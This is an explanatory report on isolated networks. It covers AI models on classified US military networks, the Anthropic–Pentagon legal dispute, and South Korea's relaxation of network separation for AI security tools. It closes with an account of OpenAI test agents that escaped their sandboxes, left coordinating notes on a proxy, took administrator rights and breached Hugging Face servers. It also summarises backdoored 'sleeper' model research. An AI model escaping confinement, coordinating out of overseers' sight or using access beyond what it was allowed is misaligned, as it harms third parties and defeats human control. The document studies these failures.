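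A weaker but more convincing version of the complacency argument is that isolation may allow neglect to last longer, even if it does not cause it. On a connected network, an old flaw may soon attract an attack, which gives the owners a reason to fix it. On an isolated network, the same flaw can remain for years without any visible consequence, so managers with too few staff will naturally put their effort elsewhere. The two well-run missile defence sites suggest that regular scans and repair plans with set dates can provide some of the missing pressure to fix flaws.

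### What audits cannot show

The auditors did not choose the five missile defence sites at random, so three failures out of five do not mean that 60% of all 104 sites had the same problem. Congress had ordered the audit after the head of the Missile Defense Agency expressed concern about threats to these systems. The CIA convened its task force because a theft had become public. Inquiries like these tend to examine places where someone already suspects trouble, so they provide little evidence of how many isolated networks run well.

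Redactions remove much of what readers need to judge how serious the faults were. The published missile defence audit omits the names of the sites and the number of flaws at each, so readers can't tell whether a failing site left a handful of flaws open or thousands. Some audits are not public at all. DoW OIG lists its 2019 follow-up on access points to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, as classified. DoW OIG's *Audit of Defensive Cyberspace Operations in the U.S. European Command* (2026) has no redacted version either.

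Even auditors with full access depend partly on what people tell them. At one Air Force installation, auditors found that a security manager had reported some flaws as fixed when they were not. In the Signal inquiry, Hegseth declined an interview, his office refused to hand over his phone, and some messages had already been deleted automatically, so the investigators had to rely partly on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*, the journalist's magazine.

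Audits also record weaknesses without tracing their consequences, and the published missile defence findings do not establish that anyone exploited the 1990 flaw or any of the others. A good estimate of how isolation affects patching would compare repair times on connected and classified networks with similar staff and budgets. The Pentagon asks its organisations every year how far they scan for flaws and install patches, but the results are blacked out in DoW OIG's 2026 review.

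## Frontier AI models on military and intelligence networks

American military and intelligence agencies now run commercial AI models on classified networks like those the inspectors examined. Developers release new models every few months, but nothing is supposed to enter a classified network until officials approve it. Most of the public detail about how the agencies manage this comes from a 2026 legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

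### How a model reaches a classified network

The government vets the company first. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months on Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Officials must also authorise the computing service that will run the model. In June 2025 they gave Claude the highest cloud approvals for unclassified and controlled unclassified work, but classified work needs a separate authorisation.

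An AI company may have to build a special version of its model for classified work. Ordinary Claude models may refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic trained a separate family called Claude Gov for national security customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025.

Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. A cloud provider hosts the model inside a secure government enclave, and users reach it through a contractor's software, such as the Maven system that Palantir runs for the military. Anthropic cannot see into the machines that hold the weights.

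Before anyone uses the model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. In Biba's terms, approval raises the model's integrity level. The evaluators base approval on the model's behaviour because nobody can yet determine everything a model might do from its weights.

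Anthropic told the court that nobody can update a Claude model the way administrators update ordinary software. The company has to train a new model, deliver it and wait for the cloud provider and the Pentagon to repeat their tests. Users keep the old model until both approve the new one.

### How far classified models lag behind public ones

In an early service of this kind, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies, Bloomberg reported in May 2024. Microsoft had worked on the project for 18 months, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read the files that analysts gave it but could not learn from them, so it could not repeat one user's secrets to another. This satisfied Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between uses. The service went live on 2 May, but the agencies still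 had to test and accredit it.

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to install o1, or another of its reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories were to share the supercomputer, which Los Alamos planned to move to a classified network.

Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and says it has supported the American military since June 2024. Both this claim and the report about Microsoft can be true, because Microsoft was deploying another company's model and was still awaiting accreditation.

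| Model | Public release | Arrival on an isolated or classified system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's isolated cloud | 14 March 2023 | Live on 2 May 2024, before accreditation | Over 13 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, offered to intelligence agencies | 4 March 2024 | June 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | 13 May 2024 | Authorised by mid-January 2025 | About 8 months |
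| o1, Los Alamos | 5 December 2024 | Plan announced on 30 January 2025 | At least 8 weeks |

These lags are not strictly comparable because the first ends with a service going live, the third with officials authorising one, and the last with a company announcing its intentions. Claude Gov has no such lag because Anthropic never released it to the public. Still, no later model in the table is known to have taken as long as GPT-4, perhaps because Microsoft had to build its isolated service from scratch.

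In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet doesn't list model versions or installation dates, so it does not show how current these models are.

The lag is also only part of a model's age. Suppose a company releases a new model every *R* days and each one reaches the classified network *L* days after its release. A model then enters service at age *L* and leaves at age *L + R*, so on average

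**age of the model in use = L + R/2**

If a company releases a model every 90 days and delivery to classified networks takes 30 days, the classified model is 75 days old on average, compared with 45 days for customers who get each model immediately. The public has a newer model than classified users do a third of the time. With GPT-4's lag of 415 days and the same release schedule, classified users would be four or five models behind.

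### The order to deploy within 30 days

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

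Hegseth also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The phrase comes from a passage about the speed of adoption, so it may refer to disagreement among the department's own offices rather than to misaligned models. He supported his judgement by describing military AI as a race, and did not estimate either risk.

The 30-day deadline leaves some time for caution, because the public can discover many faults in a new model within a month. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But the 30 days must also cover transfer, testing and authorisation. Hegseth listed certification, testing and security authorisations among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. If officials cut tests to meet the deadline, they could miss faults that public use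 would not reveal, such as mistakes on classified material.

More suppliers mean more models to test. If each of the eight companies released a new model every three months, evaluators would have 32 models a year to test, and most would be out of date within a few months of approval. The Pentagon could reduce the work by skipping some of a company's releases, but users of that company's models would then fall further behind.

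Public evidence doesn't show whether the Pentagon has met the 30-day target. Hegseth asked for measurements of deployment speed on the strategy's main projects, but he wanted them reported monthly to his deputy, not published. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven's users had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT, but Michael gave no version numbers or dates.

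The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, seems to have received one new model quickly. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and the NSA began deploying it around the middle of that month, according to news reports in the California court record. The court's order does not say whether the NSA used it on a classified network. Anthropic was then offering Mythos only to selected partners, so there was no public release from which to count 30 days.

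### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

The legal dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on a right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the declaration in two courts, where it had to explain how much control it keeps over a model after delivery.

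Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, that once Claude is running in a classified environment, the company cannot view its use, change it or shut it down, and has "no back door or remote kill switch". The deployed model does not change on its own. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual promise, which the company has no technical means to enforce on these networks.

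Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a March court filing that the company could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a WIRED report republished by AI News, identifies the provider as Amazon Web Services. According to Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon can also let cleared Anthropic engineers work on a deployed model, but only on the Pentagon's terms and under its oversight.

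This account comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems it describes. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government had not rebutted the account, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

A deployed model can become less useful even though its weights stay the same, because its knowledge and safeguards go out of date. Michael had warned of a different problem, that Claude might "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The company replied that he had misunderstood how a deployed model works.

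### The government's case shifts to updates

Michael made the government's original argument in a memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. His second declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that the Pentagon's "true concern" was the risk of Anthropic delivering a poisoned new version, not real-time access.

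The revised argument is technically stronger, because an isolated network can keep Anthropic away from a running model, but the next Claude still has to come from Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington appeals court said the military would need another model within three months, one "totally different" from the current model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Evaluators who can't see what a model has learned might approve one with a hidden fault.

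Research supports part of that worry. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained experimental models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An evaluator who never used the right trigger could have passed such a model. The experiment showed what a malicious developer could do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would do this to a customer.

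Other AI suppliers also pose this danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism. She also observed that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases.

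The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the argument about the missing off switch by reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

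CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the majority for turning a defence against foreign espionage into a tool for pressuring suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Its concern matters for safety as well as business, because a supplier that fears exclusion may be less willing to say openly what its model cannot do reliably.

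On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now.

### What the maker can no longer fix or stop

Both courts examined whether the Pentagon needed protection from Anthropic. Isolating Anthropic's model provides this protection but also prevents the company from correcting the model.

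The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that assigns risk scores to users' prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If Claude Gov behaved dangerously or someone misused it, Anthropic would probably find out only if the Pentagon or a contractor reported it. The Pentagon would have the records of what happened, but most of the people who understand the model's training would be outside the network.

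A disagreement over one military operation suggests how little Anthropic can see of Claude's use. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised the matter with Palantir, and the mission was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Anthropic had no way to look up what its model had done.

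In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The same fault would be harder to fix on a classified network, where Anthropic might have to train a replacement and wait for the cloud provider and the Pentagon to approve it.

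The Pentagon and its cloud provider can still shut down an isolated model, and an outsider who broke into Anthropic's systems could not use them to alter the running copy. But the Pentagon and the provider may not know about a fault that Anthropic has just discovered, or may not want to lose the model during an operation.

The government has since made this arrangement a general policy. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies to ensure that nobody, including the supplier, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval, according to a White House fact sheet. The fact sheet mentions no exception for urgent safety repairs. A company that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade officials to act, and the delay would depend on how quickly they understood the problem.

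Agencies that use open models can make repairs themselves instead of waiting for the developer. Mitchell reports that agencies using NVIDIA's open models on Palantir's air-gapped systems can keep refining them with feedback from live operations. This work requires specialist staff, which inspectors found lacking at some military sites.

### Six months to replace Claude

The dispute also indicates how long it takes to replace a model that a military already relies on. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A Pentagon memorandum, dated 5 or 6 March in the court papers, then set a 180-day limit, which expired on 1 or 2 September.

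On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven and Palantir's other work had moved months earlier. About a tenth of the work was therefore still running on Claude more than six months after the president's order, even though the Pentagon regarded Claude's supplier as a threat to national security.

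Several civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. Isolation cannot explain all of the difference, because these agencies were only withdrawing a tool, while the Pentagon had to keep military work going as it installed a substitute.

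Legal uncertainty may also have affected the pace, because Lin temporarily blocked one of the two designations in March. Michael did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. Changing suppliers requires new contracts and adjustments to the software around the model, so a new version from the same company should usually take less time. Six months is therefore a better guide to how long an unplanned change of supplier takes than to the normal lag of an update.

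Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake was depending on a single model. He pointed out that the same problem would have arisen if the supplier had fallen behind its competitors. With several approved models already on the network, operators could switch off a faulty one without stopping their work, but they would also have more models to test and keep current.

He also said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. This may be partly because their version of Claude was older, if the Pentagon had not brought in a new one since the dispute began.

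Isolation made the long changeover possible because the running copies of Claude did not depend on Anthropic day to day. If the Pentagon had used Claude over a live connection to Anthropic's servers, the company could have ended the service at any time.

### Four hours of work in 20 minutes

An anonymous American official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much as "would take me four hours on government systems".

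An air gap doesn't explain much of it. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, and complained mainly about missing features. GenAI.mil offered no API access, so other programs could not use its models, and the official could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. Some users may have had more access, because in July 2026 the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

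ChatGPT and Grok had only recently joined GenAI.mil, so the models available may also have explained some of the difference. But a newer model on the platform would still not have had access to the official's email. The 30-day target measures how soon a model arrives, not whether staff can connect it to their work.

The comparison is one person's estimate, and the official did not name the tasks or describe doing government work at home. But an employee who believes a private account is twelve times faster has a reason to use it for official business. The Pentagon could reduce that temptation by adding features to its unclassified platform, while keeping its classified networks as isolated as they are now.

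## South Korea's network separation rule and its relaxation for AI

South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), required the whole financial industry to keep its internal networks apart from the internet, whereas the Pentagon decides what may enter its own networks. Since 2024 the FSC has been loosening that requirement and publishing its reasons. Few other cases come as close to a natural experiment on isolation, but the experiment is imperfect because the FSC chose which firms to release from the rule, partly for their strong security.

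### The 2013 rule

On 20 March 2013, malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and some customers could not use their bank's cash machines. The government blamed North Korea. Investigators found that the attackers had spread the malware through the companies' internal software update servers. Attackers used a similar route in the 2016 breach of South Korea's military network. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) responded to the 2013 attack by making network separation compulsory in finance.

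Article 15 of South Korea's Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations requires financial companies and electronic payment businesses to separate their internal business systems from outside networks such as the internet, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). The rule is strictest for data centres, where firms had to physically separate the servers and the computers that operators, developers and security staff use to connect to them directly. This put the people who find and repair flaws under the tightest isolation, while firms could separate the networks for ordinary office work by software.

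### The first exemptions

In August 2024 the FSC (2024) acknowledged criticism that separation was "a source of inefficiency" and an obstacle to research. Most generative AI services run in the cloud, so a bank cut off from the internet could not use them. The FSC invited firms to apply for exemptions through its regulatory sandbox, which suspends a rule for approved firms under set conditions. (This is unrelated to the software sandboxes that confine AI agents.) In the longer term, the FSC wanted firms to choose their own controls and face stricter penalties and compensation claims when those controls failed.

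The roadmap also widened the use of software as a service (SaaS), which runs on a supplier's machines and is used over the internet. By January 2026, 32 firms had used 85 such programs under temporary exemptions, according to FSC's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The regulator considered this enough experience to justify a standing exemption, though the figures it cited show only that many firms wanted the software, not how safely they used it.

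The standing exemption took effect on 20 April 2026 and covers administrative and back-office work. The FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) sets out the conditions. The Financial Security Institute, the industry's security body, must screen each program first. Firms must control which devices can connect, check their own compliance every six months and report the results to their chief information security officer. They may not use the exemption to handle personal identification or credit data. The January draft also required encryption and a block on unapproved internet services.

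Under these conditions, whether a bank could use up-to-date software depended on how sensitive the data was. It could now have a current program for managing staff performance, but its customer records were still subject to the network separation rule.

### How the threat became a reason to connect

Until spring 2026, the FSC mostly justified exemptions by convenience and competitiveness, and treated security as the reason for caution. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It had found a bug that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Defending AI with AI"...Government Loosens Network Separation for Security AI*. After the announcement, officials argued that security required a connection.

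They argue that attackers can use advanced AI to find flaws and plan attacks, so a bank needs comparable tools to find its own flaws first. Suppliers usually offer the best of these tools over the internet, so a bank that obeys the separation rule is defending itself with older tools than its attackers have. The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said at an industry event in July that closing networks and restricting access "can no longer keep pace with evolving AI attacks", as The Investor reported. The vice chairman, Kwon Dae-young, compared the threat to cold viruses, which people have to manage continuously because they cannot shut them out completely (Asia Business Daily's *Financial Firms to Use Generative AI on Internal Networks*).

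The argument is sound, but it depends on how suppliers deliver their tools. A bank could run an open model inside its own network, as some American agencies do, and search its own code without a live connection. The model may be weaker than the best closed ones, and the bank would need staff who could run it. The exemption removes a South Korean legal barrier, but a supplier may still restrict a powerful model to selected customers, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos.

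The FSC announced the new exemption in May in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026). Experts would assess each applicant's security and AI skills. The regulator would then issue a one-year no-action letter, a written assurance that it would not penalise the firm for the exempted activity. Firms could use outside AI and online security software only for defence, and had to adopt substitute safeguards and report what they learned about AI-assisted attacks. On 3 September the regulator opened another round with easier entry requirements, described in the FSC's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

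| Exemption | Who could apply | Firms chosen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online office software, April 2026 | Any firm that meets the conditions | No selection | None |
| AI for security, first round | 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff | 10 | One year |
| AI for security, September round | 59 firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 staff, and 16 electronic payment businesses | 13 of up to 15 places | One year |

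The payment businesses needed at least 2 trillion won in yearly electronic transactions and more than a tenth of their sales from such services. In the September round, a firm's chief information security officer could not hold another IT post. This guards against a conflict of interest, because an officer who also runs the systems might hesitate to report weaknesses in them.

The FSC also wanted firms to repair flaws faster. In May it promised to reduce or waive penalties for minor faults caused by security patching if the firm restored service promptly and protected consumers. Its Immunity Review Committee approved the measure by early July, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026). In terms of Beattie and colleagues' cost model, this lowers a bank's own loss from a bad update, so the bank should be willing to patch sooner,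 although a customer who cannot make a payment that day loses as much as before.

### What the first round found

The ten firms in the first round included the large commercial banks Shinhan, Hana and Woori and the online bank KakaoBank, as 이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026) reported. By September, officials said the AI had analysed millions of lines of source code within hours. It also found flaws at a consistent standard regardless of the skill of the bank's security staff, according to 도 (2026), *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*.

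A fast search helps a bank with too few specialists, and the result supports the claim that isolation had kept banks from using something useful. But the search improves security only if people fix the flaws it finds, and a bank with a backlog of known flaws gains little from finding more. Financial News (2026) reported that the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects the firms, blamed several recent incidents on basic failures: firms had not installed critical patches, had left former employees' accounts active and had encrypted user data poorly. American inspectors found similar neglect on classified networks. A report of a bank's flaws could also help an attacker who steals it.

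A simple inequality captures the choice. Let *b* be the yearly probability that attackers breach a system through its existing flaws, *f* the share of that risk removed by the AI and the repairs that follow, and *a* the yearly probability of a breach through the new connection. If the two kinds of breach do equal harm, connecting makes the system safer when

**f × b > a**

Suppose the AI removes a quarter of a system's breach risk. For a system exposed to the internet with a 4% yearly chance of a breach, connecting is worthwhile if the new route adds less than one percentage point. For a well-isolated core system with a 0.2% chance, the route must add less than 0.05 points. The case for connecting is therefore strongest for systems that attackers can already reach and weakest for the core systems that separation protects best. Search results about speed do not show whether either condition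 holds.

### The breaches of autumn 2026

The FSC planned to name the firms in the September round on 7 October, but a series of attacks on financial companies began before it could. By 5 November, 37 companies had reported 40 breaches since late September, with about 473,000 records leaked, according to 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준*. Attackers also stole company-managed funds from some payment and cryptocurrency businesses. The authorities had not confirmed that any individual users lost money directly.

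Two of the banks already exempted from the rule were among the victims. *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026) reported that Shinhan lost data on about 25,000 customers and Hana on 89, while Woori detected attempted attacks but had found no leak. KB Kookmin Bank, which had no exemption, lost data on 2,091 customers through a staff mobile system.

It is not possible to tell from these numbers whether the exemption helped or hurt, because the exempted banks were large and attractive targets, had had the new tools for only a few months, and were exempt for only part of their work. A senior official said the separation rule had little direct connection with the leaks. Attackers had mainly targeted loan and work-support systems with outside connections rather than the core financial networks, according to 이 (2026), in *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나*.

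Supporters and critics of separation drew opposite conclusions from that pattern. Supporters said separation had kept the attacks from spreading and protected the most important financial data, and that firms should first secure neglected websites, such as those for loan agents. In *망 분리 완화 멈춰 선 韓금융권…해외는 감독체재 재정비*, 손 (2026) reports a view in the industry that the rule had failed and the FSC should abolish it, because firms had separated their networks and still lost data through "side doors" connected to contractors' networks.

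The supporters have the better reading of these breaches, because the attackers took data from outside the separated networks. But they have not shown that separation works, since attackers who found easy data elsewhere may never have tested it. The critics have a stronger point about priorities, because if customer data also sits in peripheral systems, a firm can obey the rule and still leave much of what matters unprotected.

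The FSC delayed its decision by about a month before choosing 13 firms, including NongHyup Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea, KakaoPay and Toss Pay. According to 서 (2026), in *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정*, it left out KB Kookmin Bank for the second time, possibly because of the leak, though nobody outside the selection process could confirm this. Meanwhile, the regulator began inspecting about 580 companies and ordered them to cut needless outside connections immediately, with chief executives held responsible for any that remained. The order is compatible with letting selected firms open a new connection for security tools, since a firm can watch a few necessary connections more closely than many forgotten ones.

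### New routes, unequal access and unclear liability

Experts interviewed by Asia Business Daily warned that using an outside AI service requires an opening in the network, which may create new attack routes. Yeom Heung-youl, a professor of information security at Soonchunhyang University, recommended several layers of defence, including "zero trust", which checks every request, even those from inside the network. Such checks limit what an intruder can do after getting in, but they don't remove the opening.

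The AI search also sends information out of the bank. An outside model has to read the bank's source code to search it, so the supplier's machines may hold both the code and the flaws found in it. In Bell-LaPadula terms, the bank has let a secret flow down to a less protected place. The April exemption's ban on personal data does not address this risk, because exposing source code can be dangerous even if it contains no personal data.

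Access to the new tools was also uneven. The September round lowered the entry requirements, but the share of eligible firms that could be admitted stayed at about a fifth (10 of 49, then at most 15 of 75). Selection also favoured firms with AI experience, and a supervisor conceded that large companies had an advantage (임, 2026, *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*). The regulator has a reason to start with these firms, because a firm with weak security could make itself less safe by connecting. Yet firms with weak security may also have the greatest need for automated help. Savings banks employ about six security staff on average, the lawmaker Park Min-kyu told a parliamentary hearing in October.

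Park also said that only 20 of the 49 firms eligible for the first round had applied, according to *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026). He blamed the one-year limit, which had no provision for renewal. A firm may reasonably hesitate to build an expensive defence that it might have to switch off a year later. The limit lets the regulator reverse a mistake, but it also discourages the investment the exemption is meant to encourage.

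Smaller firms have another option. In May the FSC arranged for the Financial Security Institute to check up to 17 firms that had not applied, and planned a support centre for others. If a shared team of specialists tests many isolated firms, each firm needs fewer permanent connections and fewer experts of its own, but a breach of the team could expose every firm it tests.

It remains unclear who pays if an outside AI leaks a bank's data or damages its systems. A no-action letter limits what the regulator will do to the bank, but it does not divide the loss between the bank, the AI supplier and the customers. Bloomingbit, a Korean news site, reported that finance still lacked concrete legal standards for who is responsible for an AI's actions. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that the FSC said on 1 December it would clarify liability for accidents, widen the exemptions and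 lift the separation rule for firms with advanced security.

### Singapore and Microsoft

In 2016, while South Korea's separation rule was in force, Singapore's government announced that it would cut about 100,000 civil servants' work computers off from the internet by May 2017. Officials could still browse on separate devices. The policy did not cover public hospitals, and in 2018 intruders stole data on about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, the country's largest public healthcare group. The government then temporarily cut hospital staff off from the internet, and a deputy prime minister said it should have done so earlier.

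A civil servant in Singapore who has lost web browsing can look something up on another device. But a South Korean bank's security team needs the outside tool to work on code kept inside the bank's network, so a second device is useless unless somebody moves the code to it. Singapore's experience therefore supports separation for office computers more than the strict South Korean rule for developers and security staff.

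On its security blog, Microsoft made a general case against wide use of network separation. A separate network needs its own servers and management tools, and its owner has to build enough capacity for the busiest day. Staff lose time moving information between devices, and some turn to private email. The network may also miss patches and new security tools, an argument the FSC later made too. Microsoft accepted separation for classified military networks and nuclear power plants, where a breach could be bad enough to justify these drawbacks.

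Microsoft sells cloud services, so it profits when governments decide against separation, and it offered no measurements of the drawbacks it listed. Its claims should therefore be checked against other evidence. The private messaging at the Pentagon supports its point about workarounds, and the first South Korean round supports its point about missing tools. Its claim that separation makes people complacent has weaker support.

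### Isolated banks and boxed AI

South Korea's experience illustrates why isolation has become more harmful to defenders. When attackers improve quickly, an isolated bank that doesn't update its defenses becomes more vulnerable. The regulator considered this risk serious enough to allow new connections at selected firms, and it largely kept to that view after the autumn breaches.

The same reasoning does not apply directly to confining an AI. The separation rule exists to keep attackers out of banks, and the AI in these tests runs on a supplier's machines outside the bank. Banks gave an outside system a view of networks that had been closed to it, rather than releasing a confined one. If they also let it run commands on those networks, they would need a way to contain its actions, and substitute controls designed for leaks and outside intruders may not do that. In December the FSC promised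 to evaluate the safety of AI models and continuously monitor their operation, which would address this risk more directly.

A developer testing a dangerous model is also in a different position from a bank, because the people confining the model need the newest defensive tools but the model itself does not. They need those tools particularly if the model can find flaws in the software that confines it. They could keep their tools current on a separate network without giving the model a connection, although each repair to the confining software would still have to cross the boundary of the isolated system.

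## The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents in the test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the spies who breached other isolated networks, these agents started inside, and nobody had told them to leave.

### An isolated environment with a package proxy

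The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for attacks.

Each agent worked in a sandbox with a command line and other ordinary tools but no direct internet access. To install software, it sent requests to Artifactory, an internet-connected commercial package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Some other tests and training runs could also read web pages through a controlled cache. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that these controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time, because some of the work needed packages or browsing.

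### From a missing file to a break-in

The events that led to the escape began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive. The agent could not reach the files, which made the task unintentionally impossible. After a long search for another way to get them, the agent tried to make the proxy fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the proxy.

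Four days later, an agent that needed an unavailable protein database deliberately left a note there asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents soon came across such notes and added their own. They could do this without a security flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages, which also let them write to the proxy.

By 26 May agents were exploiting a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet, partly using information from the notes. A month later they gained administrator rights over the proxy, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI withdrew the shared login, blocked the routes it knew the agents had abused and reported the newly found flaw to the proxy's maker, JFrog. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a rebuilt proxy, which erased the notes, and testing resumed the next day.

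The repair held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt proxy. Later that day, agents were again leaving one another notes, using a different method.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used these logins, together with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

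### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board on the rebuilt proxy to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

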